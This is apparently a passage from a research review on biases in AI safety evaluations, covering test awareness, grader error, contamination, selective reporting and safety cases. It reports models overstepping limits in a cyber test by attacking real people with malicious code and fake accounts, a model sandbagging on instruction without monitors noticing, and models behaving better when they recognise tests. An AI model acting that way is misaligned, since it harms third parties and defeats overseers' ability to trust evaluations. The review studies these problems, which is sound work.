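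*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 open models on the same harmful requests with different framings. Adding a statement that a grader would assess the response cut average compliance from 18.0% to 13.2%, a log odds ratio of −0.37. This effect is larger than the new model's apparent advantage in the invented chat tests (−0.30). Telling the models that the situation was real cut compliance even further, to 12.2%. The experiment therefore shows that framing can shift results a lot, but it does not show that these models behave better in tests than in real use, so it does not establish the paper's conclusion that benchmarks overstate safety.

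OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic comparison. OpenAI took 54,218 past internal coding tasks and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each redo the final turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol, or 53% fewer for Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags, so awareness expressed in the reasoning does not explain its better result.

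Awareness of being tested that a model doesn't voice might still affect every evaluation at once. The news outlet Transformer notes that Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the voiced rate. In Apollo Research's tests of Astra, the rate of voiced awareness was 41.1% at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

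### The October 2026 replay study

In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real people during a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which had left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer.

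In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed that run in simulation for the institute. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

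The researchers then ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios, each built around a difficult cyber challenge. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
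| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The newer models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 attacked far less than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to raise the possibility that their alignment was being tested, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs.

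These two changes are hard to separate because better alignment and better recognition of tests predict the same results. If Opus 5 never attacks when it recognises a test, its 1% comes entirely from the runs in which it did not. The attack rate in those runs depends on how many tests it recognised:

| Share of tests recognised | Implied attack rate in the other runs |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
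| 90% | 10% |
| 98% | 50% |

At 90%, Opus 5 would still be much better aligned than Mythos 5, but nearly all of the improvement would disappear at 98%. We can't tell from the model's written reasoning which row is right, because the reasoning may not mention recognition.

The reasons models gave for not attacking are slightly more informative. Opus 5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles. This is only weak evidence that better alignment explains the fall in attacks, since a model that had recognised an alignment test might write the same thing. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the fall to either cause. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

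A better experiment would change only the model's recognition of the test. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can do this by strengthening or weakening the signals associated with recognition. Earlier studies found that this changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

Astra's 32% may instead overstate the danger, if Astra attacked only because it believed that nobody could be hurt. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated while it was attacking real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. One model, Opus 5, ran the simulation in all 100 scenarios, so adding more scenarios would not correct a flaw in the simulation's realism.

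### Weak elicitation

Weak elicitation understates what a model can do, and so understates the risk. Capability tests share this error when they all use the same basic prompts, tools and time limits. An evaluator can measure it by repeating a sample of tests with more effort. If better tools and more attempts raise the success rate from 10% to 18%, the original set-up understated the log odds of success by at least 0.68. Methods that nobody tried might have raised the rate further.

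The error can be larger for some models than for others, which distorts comparisons between them. *EvalDetectBench* compared a fixed set of five questions with sets that the researchers chose for each model using a separate sample. GPT-5.4 did about as well with the fixed set as with its own, but the fixed set understated other models' ability to recognise tests by up to 0.08 AUROC. An evaluator who used only the fixed set would have mistaken part of this difference in elicitation for a difference in ability.

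Extra effort may not help if a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI found that when it told Astra to underperform in evaluations, the model could do so without the company's specialised monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra tends to underperform without instructions, but it still makes a low score weaker evidence that a model like Astra lacks a dangerous capability.

### One grader for many tests

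A grader understates risk if it misses unsafe answers and overstates it if it flags harmless ones. In their framing experiment, Nayan and colleagues measured compliance with both a simple keyword method and a language model grader.

| Framing of the request | Compliance, language-model grader | Compliance, keyword method |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
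| The situation is real | 12.2% | 17.3% |

Across 140 combinations of model and framing, the language-model grader found 21 significant effects and the keyword method found one. The two methods agree almost exactly on requests with no added framing, so checking only those requests would have made the methods seem interchangeable. An evaluator who used the keyword method on every test would have concluded that framing hardly matters, and more tests would have reinforced the mistake.

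The language-model grader could be wrong too. To find out, people have to re-mark a sample of answers from each model and each kind of test, including answers that the grader judged safe. If they check only the flagged answers, they will find false alarms but no missed failures. Ulurmak and Kurban's review covers work on graders that favour their own output, which would bias a comparison in which the grader is also one of the models under test.

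### Leaked test material

Contamination, the leak of test material into training data, can raise or lower the risk estimate. In a capability test, a model may answer from memory, which overstates its ability and therefore the risk. In a refusal test, it may have learned to refuse those particular prompts, which understates the risk. Evaluators can estimate the effect by comparing results on old questions with results on new ones of similar difficulty.

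For example, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra still did substantially better than Sol, so memorization is unlikely to explain its whole lead.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. Half of each set came from an attacker model that supplied none of Astra's training data. If Astra had refused the familiar attacks much more often than the unfamiliar ones, a single average would have overstated its resistance to new attacks.

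A model can recognize that it is being tested even when the questions are new. OpenAI suggests treating results much like those from contaminated tests when the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored.

### When one policy governs every result

Kaur considers what happens if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test. The results then depend on whether the model is unsafe only through that policy:

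$$\text{unsafe or acceptable} \;\rightarrow\; \text{policy} \;\rightarrow\; \text{all test results}$$

By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, later steps in such a chain cannot add information about the first step. So all the results together cannot reveal more about the model's safety than the policy does.

Suppose that every acceptable model behaves well throughout testing, and that 80% of unsafe models do too. The combined likelihood ratio of clean tests then cannot fall below 0.8, however many there are. A 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe could fall only to 44%, whereas 20 independent clean tests with a ratio of 0.5 each would divide the odds by about a million. Bad results remain highly informative in this example because only unsafe models misbehave.

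The argument assumes that the model recognises every test, applies the same policy to all of them, and reveals nothing about its safety in any other way. Current models fail to recognise some tests. If the 80% each fail to recognise one test in ten at random, and misbehave in 60% of those, then 20 clean tests have a combined ratio of about 0.8 × 0.94²⁰, or 0.23. The probability that the model is unsafe falls to 19%, and further clean tests would lower it more.

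The cap may also be too loose to matter. If only 1% of unsafe models behaved well throughout testing, clean results could still cut the odds that a model is unsafe a hundredfold. Kaur acknowledges that the argument does not prove how tight the cap is. The argument also does not cover evidence from outside recognised tests, such as records of real use.

### Adding methods instead of tests

An evaluator can lower the floor by using methods whose biases are unrelated. Four tests split between two methods, each with its own shared error of 0.3, have a total error of

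$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{2}+\frac{0.25^2}{4}} \approx 0.25$$

This is better than 40 tests that all use one method, but two methods often share some errors. For instance, replacing the grader doesn't fix errors caused by a setting that looks artificial.

The replay study shows why using different methods helps. The institute found the problem by letting Mythos 5 continue the task. If it had only asked the model about the consequences of an attack, the answers would often have been reassuring.

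Records of real use avoid the artificial setting of a test. Before a model's release, evaluators can instead make their simulations more realistic. Souly and colleagues built a simulated workplace whose transcripts the tested models could not reliably tell from real use. OpenAI checked its simulation of past coding tasks by showing GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asking it to pick the real one. Sol wrongly picked Astra's simulated transcript 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

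Mythos 5 could serve as a positive control for the institute's scenarios, because it had attacked real people and the scenarios detected this tendency in 60% of runs. But it rarely suspected that it was being tested. If a newer model had the same tendency but recognised 90% of the tests and held back in those, the scenarios would detect the tendency in only about 6% of runs.

Known incidents can also serve as controls for a search of records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million internal transcripts for cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity. This result puts its detection rate above 47% with 95% confidence, if those incidents are typical of what it needed to find. They may not be, since all four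 happened in tests that one partner had built. An earlier search had missed the fourth incident because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access.

### How large a bias would reverse the conclusion

When a bias remains, the evaluator can state a prior for its likely direction and size before seeing the results. For the invented assistant, the evaluator might expect the new model's better recognition of tests to lower all of its log odds ratios by 0.2, with an uncertainty of 0.3.

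| Tests | Average and 95% interval, ignoring bias | Average and 95% interval, with the prior |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four chat tests | −0.30 (−0.55 to −0.05) | −0.10 (−0.74 to 0.54) |
| Four agent tests | 0.80 (0.31 to 1.29) | 1.00 (0.23 to 1.77) |

The apparent improvement in chat is no longer clear, but the new model still looks worse as an agent. Adding the uncertainty about the bias to each test before pooling, instead of once afterwards, would reduce the standard error of the chat average from 0.33 to 0.20. If the bias is the same for both kinds of test, it cancels out of the difference between their results, which remains 1.10.

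A prior on the bias is partly a judgment, because measurements of bias usually come from other models or other tests. Evaluators can avoid choosing a prior by using tipping-point analysis, in which they calculate how large the bias would have to be to reverse the conclusion, then ask whether a bias of that size is plausible.

For the chat tests, a bias of about −0.05 is enough to bring zero into the interval, and a bias of −0.30 would account for the entire improvement. If the old model's true rate of unsafe behaviour is 10%, a bias of −0.30 means that the new model's true rate is also 10% but is measured as 7.6%. The tests would have to miss about a quarter of the new model's unsafe acts and none of the old model's. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, mentioning a grader cut compliance by 27%, so a bias this large is plausible if only the new model recognises the tests.

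A bias in the other direction would have to be at least 0.31 to bring zero into the agent result's interval, and 0.80 to explain the whole deterioration. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the true result is worse than the measured one. The measured deterioration could still be exaggerated if the new model took harmful steps because it thought the tools were simulated. The developer can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning, then repeat the agent tests in a more realistic setting.

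## Missing and selectively reported results

The methods described so far take the set of results as given. If someone chose which results to publish based partly on what the results showed, the average will be wrong even if every published test was sound. Statisticians call this publication bias. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

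Suppose the new model in the invented example is exactly as safe as its predecessor, and the developer runs many chat tests with a standard error of 0.25. By chance, about half the log odds ratios fall below zero, which favours the new model, and the developer publishes only those. Their average is

$$-SE\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = -0.25 \times 0.80 \approx -0.20$$

This −0.20 is two thirds of the −0.30 average in the four chat tests. Eight such results would have a pooled interval from −0.37 to −0.03, so the new model would look significantly safer. If the models were equally safe, four ordinary tests would average −0.30 or lower less than 1% of the time, compared with about 10% for four tests published because their results were favourable.

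The bias grows with the standard error. For tests as small as the agent tests, with a standard error of 0.5, the same rule would produce an average of −0.40.

### How results go missing

A developer may run a test and never mention it, or try several versions of a model and report only the best. It may drop a test from its next system card after the score worsens. It may also set the pass mark after seeing the results. In the invented data, a developer that had seen all eight results could announce that it tolerates odds of unsafe behaviour up to 2.5 times the old model's, so that even the worst test, at 2.46 times, would pass.

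Many of these choices also have innocent explanations. Developers retire benchmarks on which every model scores near the maximum, and they change a test's format to make it easier to run. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case in which the format affected the result. OpenAI tested its o3 model on virology troubleshooting questions with one correct choice each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on a harder version that asks for every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's format had hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill. But SecureBio published its recommended format only after the o3 report, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI chose its format to make o3 look less dangerous.

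Results can also be missing because nobody ran the test. This does not bias the average if the reason is unrelated to what the test would have shown. But agent tests cost more than chat tests, and a developer that hid nothing but skipped agent tests to save money would report a pooled log odds ratio of −0.30 for the invented assistant.

### Incentives in both directions

The direction of the bias depends on who publishes. A developer about to release a model benefits from evaluations that find no problems, while an academic benefits more from showing that a well-known model fails, because a paper reporting that an attack didn't work is hard to publish. Suppose a researcher tries ten attacks, each on a different set of 100 prompts, and each attack has a true success rate of 20%. The highest observed success rate will be about 26% on average, and the researcher is likely to put that result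 in the paper's title.

In medicine, reporting bias has favored both significant and non-significant results. Kicinski and two colleagues found in 2015 that reviews of a treatment's benefits were 27% more likely to include significant positive findings than other findings. Reviews of safety were 78% more likely to include results showing no evidence of harm than results showing significant harm.

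An evaluator who pools system cards with academic papers can't count on their opposing biases to cancel, because the balance depends on how many of each are in the pool and the papers often cover older models.

### The best of 27 versions

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns capability. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google had 10. According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the provider with 27 versions then made one model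 public, which ranked second.

Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the reported result, even if all the versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four models ranked between the two entries. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlap. They do, and chance would produce a gap of 17 points or more about 27% of the time. The overlap does not answer the objection, because a company that can choose between scores can pick one that is high by chance. With errors as large as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high on average.

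The size of the effect on real rankings is less certain. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20, which are hard to reconcile. Arena objects that these numbers come from an arbitrary assumption about how much versions differ, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. Arena's estimate is plausible, because with 3,000 votes each, the standard error would be about 6 points and the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

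Arena adds that the bias fades as users cast new votes after release. If 3,000 selected votes stay in the pool, 60% of the bias remains after 2,000 new votes and 10% after 27,000. When a company has tested more than ten versions in parallel, Arena plans to mark the score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. Arena also defends private testing as a way for companies to find their best model, which is fair, since choosing a better model is a real improvement. The software developer Simon Willison was unconvinced by Arena's first reply, which he thought did not address companies quietly withdrawing their lower scores. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

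Most safety tests can't use Arena's remedy, because nobody collects new data after the release. Suppose a developer compares ten versions of a new model with its predecessor, all equally safe, and each comparison gives a log odds ratio with a standard error of 0.25. If half the variance comes from the predecessor's results, which all ten comparisons share, the version that scores best will have a log odds ratio of about −0.27 on average. The developer can remove this bias by using one set of prompts to choose a version and reporting its score on another set.

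### What developers disclose

Pooling results requires counts, which developers rarely publish. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful answers. None of the disclosures described how far the trials depended on one another. Without the counts, an outsider can't calculate a standard error, so the test can't be included in any weighted average even though its headline figure is public.

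A report can give exact counts but omit the rate needed for a release decision. Kaur discusses the model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. The release decision needs this per-response rate because users receive individual responses.

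Several audits have compared larger parts of the record with what a reader would need.

| Audit | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | Chemical and biological tests in three system cards from spring 2025 | No card met 7 of 23 criteria |
| Reuel and colleagues | 186 developer reports and 248 later sources on social impacts | Developers' reporting was sparse, and declining on bias and environmental impact |
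| Abraham and Bucknall | Public documentation of nine model providers | Seven published safety metrics; none let outsiders tie them to the model in service |

Reed and colleagues reviewed the model cards for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro using criteria from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard that lists selective testing and disclosure as a known problem. None of the cards stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusion wrong, which makes it easy to move a threshold after seeing the results. For the virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. All three cards came out before the standard existed. The researchers chose them because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

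For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) also interviewed developers, who gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them. This suggests that much of the information is missing because developers were indifferent, not because they were hiding it. The gaps may still bias a combined risk judgment if developers measure most carefully what helps sell their products.

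In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether a published result still applies. Providers can change a model's instructions, filters or weights without announcing it. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" from May 2024 while replacing the model behind it several times. Six of the nine providers they studied also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it, so some outside results are missing because nobody felt free to produce them.

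Public reporting on outside assessments has the same gaps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as inconsistent even within one company and says system cards often mention outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods.

### Looking for gaps in the results

Meta-analysts have several methods for detecting and correcting for missing results. All of these methods need an effect size for each test, and most also need its standard error.

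A funnel plot shows each test as a point, with effect size on the horizontal axis and standard error on the vertical axis, and the most precise tests at the top. Small tests' results vary more by chance than large ones' do, so a complete set looks like an upside-down funnel. If people hid small tests with unwelcome results, one bottom corner of the funnel is empty.

Egger's test, which the epidemiologist Matthias Egger and three colleagues published in 1997, replaces the visual judgment with a regression, weighting each test by one over its squared standard error:

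$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 SE_i + e_i$$

A slope β₁ that differs significantly from zero means that small tests give systematically different results from large ones. This method assumes that only selective publication would cause such a difference.

Trim and fill estimates how many results are missing. The analyst ranks the results by their distance from the average and uses the ranks to estimate how many extreme results on one side have no counterpart on the other. The analyst removes those, recalculates the average, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. After that, the analyst restores the removed results and adds an invented mirror image of each on the other side. The adjusted average, calculated from this larger set, is right only if the full set of results would have been symmetrical.

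PET-PEESE, which Stanley and Doucouliagos proposed in 2014, extends the regression. PET, the precision-effect test, estimates β₀, the predicted effect in a perfectly precise test with a standard error of zero. If β₀ differs significantly from zero, the analyst replaces the standard error in the equation with its square and reports the new β₀, called the PEESE estimate. The square fits better when there is a real effect, because large tests then nearly always give welcome results and selective reporting hardly affects them.

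Selection models describe the filter itself. The analyst assumes that a result *y* has a relative probability *w*(*y*) of publication, for example 1 if it is favourable and something lower if it isn't. If *f* is the bell curve of results before selection, the likelihood of a published result is

$$\frac{w(y_i)\,f(y_i)}{\int w(y)\,f(y)\,dy}$$

The analyst then finds the average effect, and sometimes the publication probabilities too, that make the published results most likely. The estimate depends on how the analyst assumes a study's result affects its chance of publication.

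None of these methods works when reports state only whether something improved. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a literature review on dividing work between AI models, had only this information to work with. It instead compared how often preprints and papers with a named journal or conference reported improvement, and how many reports covered only quality or only computing cost. These checks can reveal a pattern in what was reported, but they can't correct an average for missing results.

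### Corrections that make the new model look safer

The standard corrections give badly wrong results on the eight invented tests. In a funnel plot, the four precise chat tests sit near −0.3 and the four imprecise agent tests near 0.8. The lower left corner is empty, which suggests that someone hid small tests favourable to the new model. Egger's test also detects the asymmetry, with a slope of 4.4 and a *p*-value below 0.001.

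| Correction | Average log odds ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (common-effect average) | −0.08 | 0.92 |
| Trim and fill | −0.19 | 0.83 |
| PEESE | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| PET | −1.40 | 0.25 |

Trim and fill adds two imaginary tests with log odds ratios of −1.28. PET is significant, so the analyst would report the PEESE figure and conclude that the new model has about half its predecessor's odds of unsafe behaviour. But nobody hid any results. The agent tests are small because agent runs are expensive, and they differ from the chat tests because the model behaves worse as an agent. The corrections treat the agent results, which are the only warning in the data, as an artefact and move the estimate away from them.

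Small tests in real evaluations may also differ from large ones for good reasons. A test with expert graders or a realistic workplace will have fewer trials than an automated benchmark, and may find more problems because it is a better test.

Splitting the tests by kind avoids the mistake but makes a regression on standard error impossible, both for the four chat tests, which all have the same standard error, and for the agent tests. Real standard errors would vary, but a common rule in medicine is not to test for asymmetry with fewer than ten studies, because the test would miss most real gaps. If three small tests share prompts, one unlucky sample can also push all three results to the same side, making it look as if there is a gap.

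Log odds ratios are also a problem when unsafe outcomes are rare, because their standard errors depend on the same counts as the ratios themselves. Suppose two models each have a 5% chance of misbehaving in each of 200 trials, and the old model misbehaves 10 times. If the new model misbehaves 5 times, the log odds ratio is −0.72 with a standard error of 0.56. If it misbehaves 15 times, the log odds ratio is 0.43 with a standard error of 0.42. The result that favors the new model has the larger standard error, so a funnel plot of many such tests will be lopsided even if no results are missing.

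A selection model is more useful here if the analyst applies it to one kind of test and treats the filter as an assumption to vary. For the four chat tests:

| Share of unfavourable results published | Corrected average | Approximate 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | −0.30 | −0.55 to −0.05 |
| 50% | −0.27 | −0.53 to −0.01 |
| 0% | −0.21 | −0.53 to 0.11 |

The correction is modest but enough to make the improvement uncertain. The data can't show which row is right. All four results are favourable, so a model that estimated the share from them would always give zero, whether or not the developer hid anything.

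It is often simpler to count how many hidden results it would take to change the conclusion. If the models are equally safe in chat, unfavourable chat tests will average about 0.20. One such unpublished test would bring zero into the interval for the chat tests, and six would cancel the improvement. For the agent tests, the worry would be that an evaluator published only the failures. Two hidden favourable results would bring the lower end of that interval to zero, and eight would cancel the deterioration. An evaluator who knows the developer can then judge whether one unreported chat test is likely, which it usually is.

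### Registering tests before the results

Preventing selective reporting works better than correcting for it afterward, because readers then know how many results there should be. Medicine does this mainly through trial registries. In 2004, the editors of several leading medical journals announced that they would no longer publish company-sponsored drug research unless the company had registered the trial at the start.

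For red-team evaluations, Kaur likewise recommends that developers register the harm categories, the rates they hope to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance. A useful registration would also name the model version, the grader and the number of attempts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a reporting format in which evaluators relate their conclusions to criteria they specified beforehand.

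Suppose the developer had registered eight chat tests and published four. A reader could see that four were missing and assume that they average 0.20. The average of all eight would then be −0.05, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.12, and the tests would no longer support the claimed improvement. The developer could rebut that assumption only by publishing the missing results.

Preregistration suits fixed tests better than red teaming, where an expert follows up whatever looks promising. Red teamers can still register how much time and access they will have and what counts as a success, then label the rest of their work exploratory. A working attack is still valid evidence if it was found unplanned, and only rates and comparisons need protection from selective reporting.

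A registry also has to cover every run, or a developer can repeat a registered test until it passes. With a 30% chance of passing each time, four independent attempts give a 76% chance of at least one pass. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and cap the number of versions a company may test at once, for example at three. Some runs fail because a tool breaks or a server goes down. The developer should define such failures in advance and report how many runs it threw out, since it could otherwise discard a bad score by calling it a technical failure.

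A developer that knows months ahead which tests will count can train for them, and its scores will then improve faster than its model's safety. It can reduce this risk by having an outside group keep the prompts secret until the test. Publishing the details of a biological test could also help an attacker, but the number of tests, their general subject and whether the model passed are rarely dangerous to publish. More sensitive material can go to a government office. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law for the most advanced models, describes a similar division, in which companies disclose evidence about risk and public bodies have the power to check it.

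### Who decides what outsiders publish

Outside evaluators can partly address selective reporting, provided the developer can't choose which of their findings are published. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks.

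The companies worry that evaluators working inside them could reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. That worry is legitimate, but a person who knew of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies consider secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. For example, readers need to know how many attempts a red team made to interpret its success rate, but that number may also reveal how a safeguard works.

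Anthropic and OpenAI have since shifted their positions. Both wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new ones. OpenAI said it does not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts.

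Letting a company cut specific secrets from an evaluator's report distorts the evidence much less than letting it approve the report. If the evaluator can mark each cut and state whether it affects the conclusion, readers know where the gaps are. A right to approve the report can bias the record even if the company never refuses, because an evaluator hoping for another contract may soften its findings beforehand. Anthropic's arrangement puts that pressure on new firms, which have the least reputation to protect them.

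### Public trackers

A public tracker goes further because developers don't choose which results it publishes. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models in early December 2026. The company says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. It keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

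For its November red-team competition, the tracker reports the kind of counts that Kaur found missing elsewhere. Participants made 5.7 million attempts and broke through safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, so the attempts are far from independent.

The promise to publish everything is hard to check from outside. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra but 9 for GPT-6.2 Sol, whose report has the same date, and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon. The missing tests may not apply to those models, or may still be under way, but outsiders can't tell without a list of planned tests. Keeping test items private prevents gaming, but it also keeps other researchers from judging whether the prompts measure what their labels suggest. One company writes all 17 benchmarks, so they may share a bias. Gray Swan also has a commercial stake in some comparisons,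 because its prompt-injection results include an entry under the name of its own product, Cygnet.

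## Joining unlike evidence in a safety case

The statistical methods described so far need results on a common scale, but much of what a developer knows about a model before release can't be put on one. Nobody can average a log odds ratio with ten weeks of red teaming that found nothing, an account of how engineers trained the model, and the previous model's record in use. A developer can still combine such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways for decades.

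The writer of a safety case starts from one main claim and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Suppose the developer of the invented assistant decides to release it for chat only, with its software tools switched off. The developer claims that in chat the new model behaves unsafely no more often than its predecessor. The four chat tests support this claim, with an average log odds ratio of −0.30, but only if the test prompts resemble what users ask, the grader is equally accurate on both models, and the tools are in fact off.

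Suppose the developer judges these three conditions to be 85%, 90% and 99% likely. If the tests are independent, and the evaluator had no earlier view about which model is safer, there is a 99% probability that the new model really does better on tests like these. The argument needs all four statements to be true, and if the doubts about them are independent, the probability of that is 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.99, or about 75%. More chat trials would hardly raise this figure, because nearly all of the doubt comes from the three conditions. Comparing the test prompts with real conversations could raise it a lot.

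### Chains and parallel lines

The chat argument is a chain, in which every step must hold. A long chain is weak even when each step looks strong. For eight independent steps at 95% each,

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

For an eight-step chain to have a 95% probability of holding, each step would need about 99.4% if the steps were independent. Real steps are rarely independent. If each step has a 95% probability of holding, the probability for the whole chain can range from 60%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 95%, if all the steps always fail together.

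The 66% is the probability that the argument holds. If a step in the argument fails, the claim that the model is acceptable is unsupported, but it may still be true.

Parallel lines of support each bear on the claim separately, so one can fail without undermining the others. Suppose an evaluator has four favourable results, each three times as probable if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe. (This temporarily inverts the likelihood ratio, so numbers above 1 favour safety.) If the results are independent once we know whether the model is acceptable, the ratios multiply to 3⁴, or 81, but if the last three results repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 3.

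| How the four lines relate | Combined ratio | Probability that the model is acceptable, starting from 50% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 81 | 99% |
| Each later line adds a ratio of only 1.5 | 10 | 91% |
| The last three repeat the first | 3 | 75% |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds to the first. If *C* is the claim, *E*₁ the first piece and *E*₂ the second,

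$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C, E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}$$

A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the first alone but expected if the claim is true. Someone might be 75% confident after the first result that a model is acceptable. If the second result has a 90% chance of appearing for an acceptable model and a 30% chance for an unsafe one, its overall chance of appearing is 75%, and confidence rises by a factor of 0.90/0.75, to 90%. A near copy of the first test would probably come out well again whether or not the model is acceptable. If the chance of that is 95% for an acceptable model and 85% for an unsafe one, confidence rises only to 77%.

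Most safety cases combine evidence both in parallel and in series. Several lines of evidence may support one claim in parallel but all depend on the same underlying step, which limits how strongly they can support the claim together.

### Arguments with more than one leg

Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood, who study the reliability of safety-critical software, analysed this problem in a 2003 paper on multi-legged arguments, which support one claim with separate arguments, or "legs". For a reactor's shutdown software, one leg might be statistical testing and the other a mathematical check of the program. Engineers add a second leg for the same reason they install a different backup system, in the hope that the two won't fail at once. In both cases the benefit depends on how often the two fail together.

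Suppose each of two legs establishes the claim unless its own main assumption is false, which has probability *q*. If the failures of the two assumptions correlate at ρ, the probability that both fail is

$$q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

If *q* is 10%, the remaining doubt is 1% when the failures are unrelated, 3.7% when they correlate at 0.3, and 10% when both legs share one assumption, in which case the second leg does not reduce the doubt.

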